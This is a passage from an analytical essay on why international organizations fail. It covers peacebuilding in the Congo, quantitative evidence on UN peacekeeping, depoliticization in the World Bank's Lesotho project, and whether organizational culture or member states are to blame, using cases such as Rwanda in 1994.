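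Finally, staff report what they can count, which helps explain the preference for elections that Barnett and Finnemore also noticed. A mission can easily count the polling stations it opened, but it struggles to measure whether two villages have become less likely to fight. If reports mainly list activities, managers learn what their staff did but not whether it helped.

Autesserre also describes a minority of expatriates who thought and worked differently, often with notable results. Their results are useful evidence that habits matter, because they worked in the same wars and for much the same employers as their colleagues. But people who make the effort to learn about a place may also be more capable or committed, so their habits may not fully explain their results.

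### Land and chiefs in Masisi

*Local Violence, National Peace* (Autesserre 2006) describes two disputes in Masisi, a territory in North Kivu near the Rwandan border. One was over who could be a chief. Hutu were the majority, but the Hunde and Nyanga regarded them as immigrants with no right to traditional office. In some places Hutu chiefs had taken power during the war. When a Hunde chief came back, the Hutu chiefs reportedly committed many abuses against his supporters, who were afraid to protest because Hutu dominated the army in the area.

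The other dispute was about land. Speakers of Rwanda's language, mostly Tutsi, owned about 80 percent of it through deals they had made under the former dictator Mobutu Sese Seko. The Hunde and Nyanga said the land belonged to their traditional authorities and that Mobutu had no right to sell it. Many Tutsi had fled massacres in the 1990s, and some had sold their land at very low prices. When they returned, they reportedly took back all their former land, by force if necessary, including land they had legally sold.

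Most outsiders explained the violence in North Kivu as a struggle between President Joseph Kabila and the RCD-Goma, a former rebel movement that Rwanda supported. Militias called Mai Mai, who claimed to represent the Hunde and Nyanga, did fight the RCD-Goma in Masisi. By October 2004 there was a front line again. But Autesserre found that the Mai Mai fought for local reasons rather than out of conviction about the national conflict. Politicians in Kinshasa could not settle local disputes over who owned a field by reaching an agreement with each other.

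Events in South Kivu support her interpretation. In mid-2004 the RCD-Goma lost control of the province, and most of its troops left. If the national struggle had been the main cause of the violence, the province should have become much calmer. Yet in 2005 a 200-kilometre stretch of road still passed through the territory of twelve armed groups, which were fighting over land, mines, chieftaincies and command of the militias.

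The national explanation was incomplete but not wrong. Autesserre reports that Rwanda helped North Kivu's governor to arm civilians in Masisi. For part of her account of the local disputes, she cites a 2004 report by the UN mission, so somebody in the mission knew about these disputes, but the people who decided its strategy did not use that knowledge.

The label "post-conflict" made this worse because anyone still fighting outside the peace process was now an illegal actor, whom diplomats and UN staff were not supposed to meet officially. In early 2004 this rule applied to Laurent Nkunda, a renegade officer, despite signs of a coming crisis. He captured Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, a few months later.

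Foreigners also regarded a certain amount of violence as normal for the Congo. They intervened when something shocked them, such as when militias killed peacekeepers in the Ituri district and UN officials feared a genocide there. But they mostly aimed to reduce the violence to its usual level. They spent more than $500 million on the elections, and Autesserre thinks some of this should have gone to resolving local conflicts. That is plausible, but nobody tried it on a large scale, so we can't tell from her research how much violence it would have prevented.

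Barnett and Finnemore look for the causes of failure inside each organization. Autesserre objects that the UN, embassies and aid groups had different cultures and interests but made similar mistakes. She argues that the reluctance to work locally came from the internal cultures of the UN and the embassies, while the enthusiasm for elections came from ideas that peacebuilders everywhere shared. Only the reluctance to work locally is a pathology by Barnett and Finnemore's definition.

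### The statistical evidence for peacekeeping

Quantitative researchers are much more positive about peacekeeping. The political scientist Page Fortna compared cease-fires in civil wars with and without peacekeepers. *Pay for Peace* (Craig 2007) reports her finding that, since the end of the Cold War, UN peacekeepers had reduced the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80 percent. If 40 percent of cease-fires would otherwise have failed, for example, peacekeepers would cut this to between 8 and 20 percent.

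*Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård, 2019) estimates how peacekeeping affects the chance that a conflict will start, escalate, continue or return, and simulates the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In the simulation, if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, there would have been up to two-thirds less major armed conflict than with no peacekeeping, and 150,000 more people would have lived. The UN did not follow that policy, and the estimated effect of the peacekeeping that took place is smaller. PRIO's *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here’s How We Tabulated This* says that without it, three to four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013.

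These studies look at whole countries, but Nomikos's chapter *International Peace* looks at the local violence that concerns Autesserre. Nomikos divided African countries with UN missions into squares about 50 kilometres across and compared squares that had peacekeepers with similar ones that did not. An extra 1,000 peacekeepers was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the chance of violence between communities breaking out in a square the next month. That is a meaningful reduction, because the model predicts such violence in roughly 5 to 15 percent of squares in a given month when there are no peacekeepers within 1,000 kilometres.

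Nomikos acknowledges that this is only an association. In Mali, the UN tended to send troops where disputes were most likely to escalate, which would make peacekeeping look less effective than it is. National studies could have the opposite bias, since armies that agree to admit peacekeepers may already be more ready for peace. Still, studies using several research designs find effects in the same direction. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed this research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that scholars should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and ask how, when and why it does.

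### Can both findings be true?

The good average results for peacekeeping are mostly compatible with Autesserre's criticism, because the researchers make different comparisons. Fortna and Hegre's team compared having peacekeepers with not having them, while Autesserre compares what missions did with what they could have done. A mission may prevent a return to full-scale war and still waste many chances to prevent killings over land. Walter and colleagues call for research into which specific practices work, so the average results do not show that short postings or life in compounds are good practices.

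In the Congo, the national settlement held in the sense that former enemies shared a government and foreign armies had officially left. Yet a year after the war's official end, more than 1,000 civilians were still dying every day, most of them from disease and malnutrition that aid could have prevented if violence had not kept it from reaching people.

However, the statistics count against Autesserre's strongest language. In 2009 she wrote that the peacebuilders' outlook had "ultimately" doomed their efforts, and she repeated the claim in *The Continuing Trouble with the Congo* (Autesserre 2012). The publisher's description of *Peaceland* makes the weaker claim that interventions often fail to reach their full potential, which fits the statistics much better.

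Researchers also disagree about the role of outsiders. Nomikos, in *Understanding Interventions to Stop Local-Level Violence*, accepts that the UN may rely too heavily on national deals, but argues that its peacekeepers can prevent local violence because they are outsiders. People cooperate with a rival group if they expect a patrol to punish whichever side attacks first, and they are less likely to expect this of soldiers with ties to one side.

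In a comparison of peacekeepers by origin, an extra 1,000 African troops from outside the region was associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the monthly chance of communal violence. Troops from the same region, who presumably understood local society better, made no clear difference. Nationality is a crude measure of whether local people see a soldier as impartial, but Nomikos also ran experiments in Mali. In one, 874 people read about a land dispute between two families from different ethnic groups. Some also read that a UN or French patrol had discovered the dispute, and everyone then said whether they expected violence. Nomikos reports that the experiments support the theory.

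But outsiders can learn about local disputes. In February 2021, UN commanders in South Sudan heard about cattle raids near the town of Mayom and set up a temporary base there. Mongolian peacekeepers patrolled the area and followed its disputes. When one escalated in April, troops with no stake in it arrived within three hours and calmed it. This required the kind of local information that Autesserre says peacebuilders usually lack.

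### Danger, rotation and biased informants

Peacebuilders can answer that they stay in compounds because people might kill them. Autesserre replies that danger cannot explain their priorities in the Congo. Foreign officials treated the enormous security problems of holding elections there as manageable, even though the country was vast and had hardly any infrastructure. Her reply is only partly convincing, because she also says that organizing elections was less dangerous than mediating between armed groups.

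She makes a similar argument about sovereignty. Some officials said local disputes were the Congolese government's business, but foreign diplomats closely supervised the writing of the country's constitution, which is surely more a matter of sovereignty than a dispute over a village boundary.

Rotation also has a purpose, since people who stay for years may make friends on one side of a conflict. Nomikos lists the constant rotation of troops among the reasons local people see the UN as impartial. But Autesserre's evidence mainly concerns diplomats and civilian officials, so a mission could keep rotating its soldiers while its analysts stayed longer.

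The most awkward objection is that local people have their own interests. In Masisi, a Hunde chief and a Hutu chief would have given opposite accounts of the same field. Autesserre acknowledges that most Congolese authorities and religious leaders were unable or unwilling to make peace locally, or were helping to cause the violence, so she doesn't propose simply deferring to them. She suggests, among other things, placing a civilian at each UN observation site to monitor tensions and recommend solutions. That person could compare the rival accounts. Her suggestion of a ten-year transition is more vulnerable to the objection. She thinks the population would probably have welcomed it, but notes that most national politicians and militia leaders wanted to postpone the elections to keep their positions.

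### What happens when peacekeepers leave

In 2009 Autesserre wrote that no UN peacekeeping mission had a specific program on local violence. That has changed, at least on paper. According to Nomikos, the mandates of all the UN's current large, multi-purpose missions in sub-Saharan Africa include preventing communal conflict. But some missions are closing, and the one in Mali, where Nomikos found many local gains, ended abruptly in 2023.

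*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng 2025) examines what happens after such departures. It uses data on peacekeepers' locations and conflict deaths across Africa from 1994 to 2020 to compare how violence changed over time in places with and without peacekeepers. The arrival of peacekeepers led to a lasting fall in the likelihood of conflict. Deaths also fell at first, but they rose in the long run as peacekeepers withdrew. Satellite images of night-time lights, a rough measure of economic activity, showed little sign that local economies had recovered.

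One would expect this pattern if peacekeepers had suppressed disputes without settling them, though Zeng did not measure whether anyone had settled them. Lack of money or political reasons also sometimes lead the UN to withdraw before a place is stable, so leaving too early may explain some of the later deaths.

Shrinking missions strengthen the case for localization, or letting local organizations control more of the money and make more of the decisions. Autesserre had already suggested paying Congolese groups to build markets, schools or clinics between hostile communities to give their members reasons to meet. These groups would remain after the foreigners left, but there were too few of them to deal with all the local conflicts, even while the UN's largest mission was in the country.

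## Presenting political choices as technical ones

Foreign officials in the Congo treated elections as a technical job, although the date and rules of an election help decide who governs. This is an example of depoliticization, which means presenting a choice between competing interests or values as a technical matter for experts. In *Why International Organizations Hate Politics* (2021), Maertens and Louis define the term more broadly to include any process that makes an issue, a person or an organization seem outside politics.

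One way to recognize depoliticization in the narrower sense is to ask whether well-informed people with different interests would still disagree. Suppose a government plans a road with a bridge. A mining company's engineers and a village's engineers should agree on how much weight the bridge can carry if they have the same measurements. But the company wants the road to reach its mine and the village wants it to reach the market, and no measurement will settle which route to take. An official who claims that the engineers have chosen the route is depoliticizing the choice.

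The test can mislead when the evidence is poor, because experts may then disagree without any conflict of interest. A question is technical if a better study would end the disagreement and political if ending it would take a vote, a bargain or compensation, though many questions are a mixture of the two.

An engineer gives honest technical advice by telling the minister what each route would cost and which villages it would miss. An engineer who reports only that the northern route is "optimal" has also decided how much those villages matter. Depoliticization also differs from neutrality, since a mediator can avoid taking sides while openly calling a dispute political. It doesn't require secrecy, because officials can depoliticize a decision in a report that anybody can read. A cabinet may also hide a decision without depoliticizing it, as when everyone knows the decision is political.

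### The World Bank's picture of Lesotho

The best-known study of depoliticization is *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), by the anthropologist James Ferguson, about Lesotho, a small kingdom surrounded by South Africa. Barnett and Finnemore use it as their main example of insulation.

The Bank's country report on Lesotho (World Bank 1975) drew on a visit by two officials in June and July 1973 and a return visit by one of them in March 1974. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), a reader's essay on Ferguson's book, quotes the report's description of Lesotho as a "traditional subsistence peasant society" that was "virtually untouched by modern economic development". According to the report, poor soil and failed crops had driven most young men to look for work in South Africa. The report recommended better farming methods and better access to markets.

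Ferguson found that the villagers were mainly miners' families. Men from Lesotho had been going to work in South Africa since the nineteenth century. Even in a good year, a typical household in the area he studied grew less than half its own food. When people complained about their economic situation, they talked about labour practices and South African immigration law, and rarely about farming.

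The Bank's own figures support him. The World Bank's *Travel briefs, Lesotho* (1980) put crops at 6 percent of rural incomes in 1976, livestock at 11 percent and money from migrant workers at 71 percent. Staff prepared this folder for a visit by the Bank's president, Robert McNamara. They may have learned some of this after 1975, so the folder can't show that the Bank ignored what it already knew when it wrote the country report.

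In the report, for example, the Bank's economists misread why families kept large herds of underfed animals and seldom sold any, even when they needed money. They concluded that the cattle were too poor to sell or that their owners could not reach a market. But Ferguson's interviewees knew where the market was and followed the price almost daily. They kept cattle as savings for when they became too old or too badly injured to work in the mines. Men also used cattle for bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. *The Ironies of Development* (Freund, 1990), a review of Ferguson's book, notes that the owners' wives often resented the large herds because they thought keeping too many animals made their families miserable.

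Better information would have corrected the Bank's mistake about markets, but it would not have settled the argument between husbands and wives, who disagreed about selling even though both knew the facts.

The Bank's economists also left out national politics. The opposition apparently won the 1970 election, but the prime minister, Leabua Jonathan, annulled the result and stayed in power. In a passage in Thought Provokers' *Constructing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)*, Ferguson says that development writers knew the government was unelected, but that this was "necessarily left unspoken in a World Bank report". The 1980 folder supports his account, since it shows that staff told McNamara plainly what had happened. They also warned that reducing the country's herds would be politically difficult because a small minority owned nearly half of the animals. A US State Department pamphlet in the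 same folder, on sale to the public, also described the annulled election.

### What the Thaba-Tseka project did

In 1975 the Bank, Canada's aid agency and the government of Lesotho began a development project in the mountains of Thaba-Tseka. According to Ludewig's *Reading Notes*, they concentrated on livestock because about 90 percent of the land was suitable only for grazing. By 1980 the project had grown to include roads, public services and local government.

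The planners intended to control the number of animals and where they grazed, but they had no legal power to do so. A chief let them start a grazing association on 1,500 hectares, which they had fenced by 1979. A Canadian evaluation that year called the association "an outstanding achievement". According to Ferguson's account, reproduced in Thought Provokers' *Practicing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)*, by the end of 1980 people had knocked down or cut much of the fence and stolen the gates, and the manager's office had burned down.

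Other schemes did no better. Villagers uprooted the saplings in woodlots meant to provide firewood, and somebody drove the project's breeding ponies off a cliff. Astral Codex Ten explains that the government had taken some of the best farmland for the trees and ponies without compensating the farmers, yet officials wondered whether the local people were lazy. Deciding whose field should become a woodlot is a political question, which knowing more about trees would not have answered.

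The project also provided hundreds of jobs, mostly in road building. It recruited workers through Village Development Committees, which were organs of the ruling party, and people often alleged that the party's supporters got the jobs. When Ferguson asked the project's coordinator about this in 1983, the coordinator seemed genuinely unaware of the committees' political role. The project used them because the government had told it to. "We can't afford to get involved with politics," the coordinator said. By leaving politics to the government, the project let the ruling party control who was hired.

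Thaba-Tseka failed as an agricultural project, but it left behind a new district administration, better roads and a larger military presence. Ferguson argued that such projects regularly expand "bureaucratic state power" while making the expansion look like a technical service to the poor, which is why he called development an anti-politics machine. In *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1*, he told Gilman and Ticktin that he had stopped asking why projects failed and started asking what they did. He also explained that the expanded state had more offices, employees and procedures but still had little control over people's lives.

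Ferguson did not think anyone had to plan this outcome. That makes his claim more plausible than a conspiracy theory, but also harder to test, because one can't look for a plan. Freund considers the idea fertile but "somewhat unproven", which seems fair. Lesotho's government created the new district alongside the project, and a study of one project cannot rule out that the government would have extended its administration into the mountains anyway.

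Talk of development does not always suppress politics. *Development, politics, and the centralization of state power in Lesotho, 1960-75* (Aerni-Flessner, 2014) found that between 1960 and 1970, politicians in Lesotho used such talk to argue about political participation. Aerni-Flessner dates the anti-politics machine to the mid-1970s, when there was more aid, and says that the turn to authoritarian rule contributed to the change. Prime Minister Leabua Jonathan had already excluded politics by force, which made it easier for experts to exclude it too.

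### How and why organizations depoliticize

The anthropologist Tania Murray Li developed Ferguson's argument in *The Will to Improve* (2007), a study of development programs in Indonesia. Li uses "rendering technical" to describe how experts turn a complicated situation into a bounded problem that matches the remedies they can offer. If farmers are poor because a powerful neighbour took their land, for example, an agency that offers training will tend to describe their problem as a lack of skills and not discuss the land, though the training may still be useful.

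At the World Bank, the pressure to approve loans gave staff another reason to define problems as technical ones. Some of them admitted in a 1978 appraisal of Thaba-Tseka that the project's technical measures were of "little significance" without structural changes that the project had no power to make. Li also stresses that experts try to close off political questions but often fail. The people who cut the fence in Thaba-Tseka, for example, had not accepted that grazing was a technical matter.

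Lucile Maertens and Marieke Louis extend the analysis from development projects to international organizations in general. Maertens worked at the UN Environment Programme for three months in 2011, and its staff told her that governments accepted the programme because it was less political than other bodies. Yet its reports recommended that Afghanistan set up strong environmental authorities and that Sudan improve its legislation. Louis attended meetings of the International Labour Organization, where a Canadian government delegate insisted that there was nothing political about their position.

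Staff of international organizations can depoliticize an issue through expertise, format or time. They can appeal to expert knowledge, for instance by reducing a problem to an index. They can present a contested recommendation in a neutral format, such as a list of "best practices". Or they can let a dispute lose momentum through further reports and rounds of negotiation. They may do this because it is the practical way to get things done, because it can make the organization look legitimate, or because it can help officials avoid responsibility for the result.

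Maertens and Louis accept that all this can happen unintentionally, and that officials can use the same methods to draw attention to a political conflict. Their scheme is therefore flexible, but finding a delay or an index proves little. A researcher still has to show that the method removed a real choice from view, and Maertens and Louis do not try to measure how often such methods succeed.

### What is wrong with it?

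Critics complain that depoliticization hides the people who lose. An economist can show that a project will make a district richer on average without mentioning the families whose fields it will take. Critics also complain that depoliticization can move decisions from people who have to answer for them, such as members of a parliament, to unelected officials. This second complaint has less force in Lesotho, where Jonathan had dissolved the elected parliament and later appointed another, so returning decisions to the government would not have made them accountable.

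A third complaint is that officials who think a question is technical mistake opposition for ignorance. When livestock owners in Thaba-Tseka explained that the improved breeds were less hardy and would need expensive fodder, officials almost always recorded this as a lack of understanding. Barnett and Finnemore cite Guy Gran's similar finding that the World Bank sorted rural people into categories such as "peasant" and "farmer" and recognized only some of them as having knowledge relevant to development. The Bank could then overlook objections from the others, even correct ones.

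An organization can invite its critics to take part and still present political choices as technical ones. Maertens and Louis describe the anthropologist Birgit Müller's research on the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and genetically modified crops. The organization presented itself as an honest broker and treated food as a scientific and technological matter. It encouraged its opponents in civil society to participate but controlled how they did so, and in Müller's view it ended up favouring the crops' supporters.

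### The functionalist defence

Functionalists such as the political scientist David Mitrany wanted to keep politics out of international organizations to help prevent war. They thought that states that could not agree about borders or ideology might still work together on practical needs. Two hostile governments can exchange mail, for example, without deciding which owns a disputed province. Functionalists hoped that such cooperation would, over time, make states depend on each other and soften their political conflicts.

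Lesotho's dealings with South Africa offer some evidence that governments can cooperate on a technical project while disagreeing about politics. Lesotho's government sharply criticized South Africa's racial policies and in the late 1970s complained to the UN Security Council about a border closure. Yet the two governments were planning dams in Lesotho to supply South Africa with water. A senior World Bank official advised Lesotho and attended its meetings with the South Africans, and by 1980 both sides had agreed to a detailed feasibility study. Progress would have been much harder if they had first had to settle their dispute over apartheid.

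The same case also shows the limits of the argument, because technical talks kept the plan alive but did not soften the conflict in the way Mitrany had hoped. The World Bank staff who briefed McNamara thought an earlier round of talks had probably collapsed for political reasons, although the stated reason was the price of water. The governments signed a treaty only in October 1986, nine months after a South African blockade had helped bring down Jonathan.

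The political scientist Robert Cox objected that functionalists saw technicians as the good guys and politicians as the bad guys, and so overlooked the power relations behind technical work. Ernst Haas, who was sympathetic to functionalism, conceded that making a subject uncontroversial is itself a political process. Their points suggest that somebody has to decide which conflicts to set aside, and that the people harmed may be absent when the decision is made. Negotiators can leave apartheid off the agenda, but if they also leave out the villagers whose valleys the dams will flood, they may easily reach an unfair agreement. Neither point shows, however, that states would cooperate more if experts emphasized every conflict of interest.

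### Declaring a health emergency

Both arguments apply to the World Health Organization's power to declare an international health emergency. Under rules that nearly every state has accepted, an event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General decides after hearing from a committee of outside experts.

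In July 2022 the World Health Organization's emergency committee considered mpox, a viral disease then spreading mainly among men who have sex with men. Nine members opposed declaring an international emergency and six supported it. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. The members had seen the same data and disagreed partly about how the outbreak would develop, which was a technical question. But opponents also worried that a declaration would increase the stigma against the men most affected. Epidemiology can't determine how much stigma to risk for a faster response, because that depends on a judgment about values.

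Declaring an emergency can also harm particular countries. When the committee advised against declaring one over Ebola in the Congo in June 2019, one concern was that other governments would react by restricting travel and trade. Those restrictions would have harmed the Congo while making the countries that imposed them feel safer.

The functionalist defence is still persuasive here. If member states had to vote on every declaration, governments would use each outbreak to protect allies and embarrass rivals, and the disease would spread while they bargained. Medical criteria let officials act faster and without accusing anybody. The mpox decision suggests that officials can keep this advantage while being open about the judgements that medical criteria don't settle, because the organization published the arguments on both sides and Tedros took responsibility for the choice.

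### Can something useful be a pathology?

Under Barnett and Finnemore's definition, depoliticization is not a pathology when it helps an organization achieve its stated objectives, however unfair it is to the people who lose. For example, if an organization's job is to help two hostile governments cooperate, technical language that gets them to negotiate serves that purpose.

It is easy, though, to confuse doing the job with keeping the organization busy. Ferguson thought that development writers were trying to describe problems in a way that justified the next project, rather than to do good anthropology, and they were very good at it. This helped their agencies raise money and start work, but it did not help the farmers of Thaba-Tseka, whose incomes the project was supposed to improve. The project was therefore dysfunctional by its own standard.

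It is less clear whether the Bank's culture was the cause. Its founding agreement, which the member states wrote, forbids it to interfere in a country's political affairs and requires its officials to consider only economic matters. That rule largely explains why they did not mention the annulled election in a published report. But no instruction from the member states explains why they mistook the cattle that miners kept as savings for a failure of the cattle market.

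## Is the culture to blame, or the member states?

In Lesotho, a rule that the member states wrote explains why the World Bank kept quiet about the annulled election, but not why its economists misunderstood the cattle. Responsibility for most failures is harder to separate, because governments and staff have usually both contributed and each has reasons to blame the other.

To blame an organization's culture for a failure, a critic has to establish four things:

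1. The staff's conduct defeated the organization's stated mission.
2. The member states did not require that conduct.
3. The staff had a realistic alternative.
4. The organization's own rules and beliefs explain why they did not choose it.

Most of the disagreement is about whether member states required the conduct and whether staff had an alternative. But blaming the culture also requires evidence that rules and beliefs influenced the staff's choices, because staff who are free to choose may choose badly for other reasons, such as overwork, poor information or disputes over budgets.

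The rival argument is that member states sometimes leave the staff no good choice. States may quarrel over what an organization should do, or not want it to succeed in a particular case, and its staff then have to choose "between the bad and the awful". Barnett and Finnemore describe this argument fairly, although they disagree with it as a general account. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane's remark that organizations often adopt policies because they are weak, not because they are strong and autonomous.

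Officials often submit a worse proposal without being ordered to, because they expect the member states to refuse a good one. The Secretariat did this when it cut Dallaire's estimate of the troops needed in Rwanda. The United Nations inquiry thought the officials were probably right about what the Security Council would accept, but the states had not formally required the cut, and the officials had not tried submitting the original estimate.

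### Four tests

A researcher can start by checking whether the staff had discretion, meaning they could have done something differently on their own authority. If they had none, their culture can't have made the difference. If they had some, culture is a possible explanation, but still unproven.

Resistance to state wishes is stronger evidence that the culture is to blame. When staff continue a harmful practice after powerful members have asked them to stop, those members are unlikely to be the cause. Staff can hold out against governments. *Unintended Agency Problems* (Bradford, Gadinis and Linos, 2018) describes how the European Court of Justice built up the right to move freely within the European Union from scant treaty language, and how EU institutions kept defending it despite mounting criticism in Britain. By the EU's own standards, however, that was not a failure. Resistance is evidence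 of pathology only if the conduct that staff defend defeats the organization's mission.

Governments also change their minds. If pressure from states caused a practice, it should fade after the pressure stops, once the organization has had time to finish projects and replace staff. A practice that continues for many years afterward is more likely to be a habit.

Another approach is to compare organizations with the same members. If one does much worse than another, membership cannot explain the difference. Member governments may still be responsible, because they interfere more in some organizations than in others.

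| Test | UNHCR and refugee returns | UN Secretariat in 1994 | World Bank lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for discretion | Yes: it withdrew from returns in Bangladesh in 1992 but cooperated in 1994 | Yes over what to tell the Council, but little over troop numbers | Yes: staff designed the projects and made the forecasts |
| Resistance to state wishes | Little: some offices pushed returns without much outside pressure, but not against governments' wishes | None: its caution suited the Council's most powerful members | Some: borrowers complained about the quality of appraisals |
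| Persistence after state wishes change | Unclear: many governments still want returns | No: the Secretary-General proposed force before the Council would accept it | Unclear: the pressure to lend lasted, but so did governments' demand for loans |
| Different conduct under the same members | No good comparison | Slight: a UN human rights investigator had raised the possibility of genocide in 1993 | No good comparison |

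The case for blaming culture is strongest for the World Bank's inflated forecasts, which helped neither borrowers nor shareholders. For UNHCR, the evidence suggests that officials wanted returns for their own reasons, but it is hard to say how they would have behaved if governments had wanted refugees to stay. For the Secretariat, the answer depends almost entirely on the decision not to brief the Council. The comparison with the human rights investigator adds little, because an investigator who raises an alarm doesn't have to find troops or risk losing them.

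### How the Rwanda inquiry divided responsibility

The inquiry blamed the Secretary-General, the Secretariat, the Security Council, the mission (UNAMIR) and the wider membership. It then examined each failing separately, and who was to blame varied.

| Failing | Whom the inquiry held responsible |
|---|---|
| A weak mandate and too few troops at the start | The Secretariat first, then the states that pressed for a smaller force, and the Council |
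| Missing supplies and equipment | The peacekeeping department and the countries that sent troops |
| Poor analysis of the warnings | Mainly the Secretariat |
| Treating the genocide as a broken cease-fire | The Secretariat, the mission's leaders and the Council's members |
| Cutting the force in April | The Council, though the Secretary-General could have argued harder against it |
| Delay in calling the killing genocide | The Council |
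| The lack of reinforcements from May onwards | The great majority of member states |

The inquiry called the lack of resources and will the "overriding failure", which puts much of the blame on governments. The United States had proposed the amendments that weakened the mission's original mandate. The Council then kept asking the Secretary-General to find savings, including on the day before the killing began. Governments were slow to supply the reinforcements the Council approved in May, yet thousands of troops were suddenly available in June for a separate French-led operation.

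Other findings support Barnett's explanation. In a report on the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia, Kofi Annan, by then Secretary-General, had criticized an "ideology of impartiality even when confronted with attempted genocide". The inquiry endorsed this criticism and counted the ideology among the UN's key failings in Rwanda. But it also found that headquarters had kept UNAMIR neutral because officials believed the Council would support nothing more. It did not examine whether officials would have been equally cautious under a bolder Council.

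Rwanda's government held a seat on the Council from January 1994, and both UN officials and Council members told the inquiry that this limited what the Secretariat felt able to report. But this is a poor excuse for not passing on the January warning, because headquarters had already ordered the mission to give that information to Rwanda's president, so there was little left to hide from his ambassador.

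### Do organizations do better when states leave them alone?

In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) studied 54 international institutions between 2008 and 2018. Most were organizations of states, but a few also had private or non-governmental members. Institutions with more freedom from governments performed better, though they should have performed worse if staff culture were the main danger.

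Lall measured performance using evaluations by five donor governments and a network of 18 donor countries. Lall measured actual autonomy mainly through a survey of senior officials, who answered questions such as who sets the agenda and whether governments can block decisions. The measure of formal autonomy came from the institutions' written rules. Formal and actual autonomy had almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.05.

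Actual autonomy predicted good ratings, but formal autonomy did not. An increase of one standard deviation in actual autonomy, a fairly typical difference between institutions, went with a rise from the median rating to the 74th percentile. The same increase in formal autonomy went with a rise to only the 52nd. Both estimates control for the number of members, their political differences and the range of issues.

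Lall argues that governments share a goal when they found an organization, but each can later gain by using it for national purposes. This is illustrated by three food agencies in Rome that have nearly every state as a member: the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. In the donors' ratings, the Fund came 9th of the 54, the Programme 11th and the FAO 44th. The FAO has the most formal independence, but Lall found that large farming countries, especially the United States, had used it to protect their own agriculture. The other two had built alliances with civil society groups and did work that governments found hard to monitor. So when organizations with the same members perform differently, the cause may be state interference rather than culture.

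The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, because governments may interfere less in organizations that already do well. Lall used a second statistical model to separate the two effects and found signs of both, with stronger evidence that autonomy improves performance. But this model assumes that outside partners help an organization only by making it more independent, and a charity that helps deliver food surely also improves results directly.

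The study also can't rule out harm from culture, which Lall left out because it is hard to measure objectively. But Lall criticizes Barnett and Finnemore for building their theory on three cases that differed little in autonomy or performance. Some of the organizations they criticized also score well in the donors' ratings, where the World Bank came first, the IMF 19th and UNHCR 22nd. These ratings count against the idea that freedom from governments usually makes an organization fail. They don't refute criticism of what the three organizations did in the 1990s, however, and donors may value the Bank for reasons its borrowers don't share.

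### Following the leading state without orders

Officials can also use their freedom to give a powerful government what it seems to want. Liu, in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, studied 630,500 job postings at 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024. Liu sorted 3,106 postings by hand and used them to train a language model, which classified the work each job involved. The organizations often advertised jobs that went beyond their formal mandates.

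Liu defined an organization's leading state as the member with the largest economy, and used speeches at the UN General Assembly to judge which issues that state cared about. The study compared how hiring changed in different groups of organizations after an issue became prominent. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of work on artificial intelligence (AI) and telecommunications in new jobs rose by about 24 percentage points in organizations whose leading state had become more interested in AI, relative to organizations far removed from the subject. Liu found no significant increase where the leading state had not become more interested. The results for climate change around the 2015 Paris negotiations were similar, with a rise of about 27 points.

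The AI result is less precise than it sounds. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because few postings concerned AI alone. Liu also classed the United States and China as not prioritizing international cooperation on AI, although both had mentioned the subject in their speeches.

Donald Trump's election in November 2016 tested whether organizations' attention to climate change would persist when the American government was about to lose interest but the problem remained. Over the following year, the climate share of new jobs in American-led development organizations fell by about 26 percentage points relative to organizations led by other states. Across all American-led organizations, the fall was about 9 points, which could be due to chance. But advertising different jobs is easier than changing how economists appraise a project, so the result is weak evidence about deeper habits.

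Governments do not seem to have brought about these changes directly through funding. Liu compared the postings with records of earmarked contributions, which donors restrict to a particular purpose. In the 90 organizations with both kinds of data, more earmarked money for climate in one year did not predict more climate work in the next. The 14 people Liu interviewed, who had worked at 11 organizations between them, described senior managers who tried to anticipate what the leading state would value. At the World Bank, junior staff could explore their own interests, but managers chose among their proposals with the major shareholders in mind.

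Managers sometimes went further than the leading state wanted. In 2023 the American government supported international cooperation on climate change, yet a senior Treasury official told the IMF that it "should not be experts on climate issues". The IMF's managers had taken up an American priority but were doing work that the Americans wanted somebody else to do, so a study that looked only for obedience or defiance would misread their behaviour.

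Lall's results concern performance and Liu's concern the choice of topics, so both can be right. But together they raise a problem for Lall's survey, because officials who say they set their own agenda may be setting it by guessing what Washington wants.

### How governments and officials shift blame

In April 2020 President Trump stopped American funding for the World Health Organization, accusing it of "severely mismanaging and covering up" the spread of the coronavirus. Lall reports that many people thought Trump was trying to deflect criticism of the American government's own response. Governments can blame an international secretariat at little political risk, because it has no voters and can't easily attack its largest donor. Such an accusation may still be partly true. Lall also criticizes the WHO's preparations for epidemics, and the WHO came 43rd in the donors' ratings.

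Officials shift blame too. On 31 May 1994, Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali reported to the Security Council that UNAMIR's mandate had not allowed it to act when the killing started, and that the international community seemed paralysed. The report mentioned the January cable only indirectly, as a request to seize some weapons. Several Council members later blamed the Secretariat for giving them poor information. Both complaints had some basis, but they also suited the people who made them.

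Statements made after a failure are therefore weaker evidence than documents written before it. Drafts are particularly useful. In March 1994 the mission in Kigali drafted a report for the Council that asked for 48 more military observers, but the final version left the request out. This shows that the mission's request never reached the Council, whatever anyone said later about the Council's unwillingness to help.

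### Causal and moral responsibility

A person can help cause a disaster without being at fault. Belgium's troops gave Rwanda's extremists a target. But the inquiry did not condemn the decision to invite them, because both sides in Rwanda had accepted them and no other country had offered troops as well equipped.

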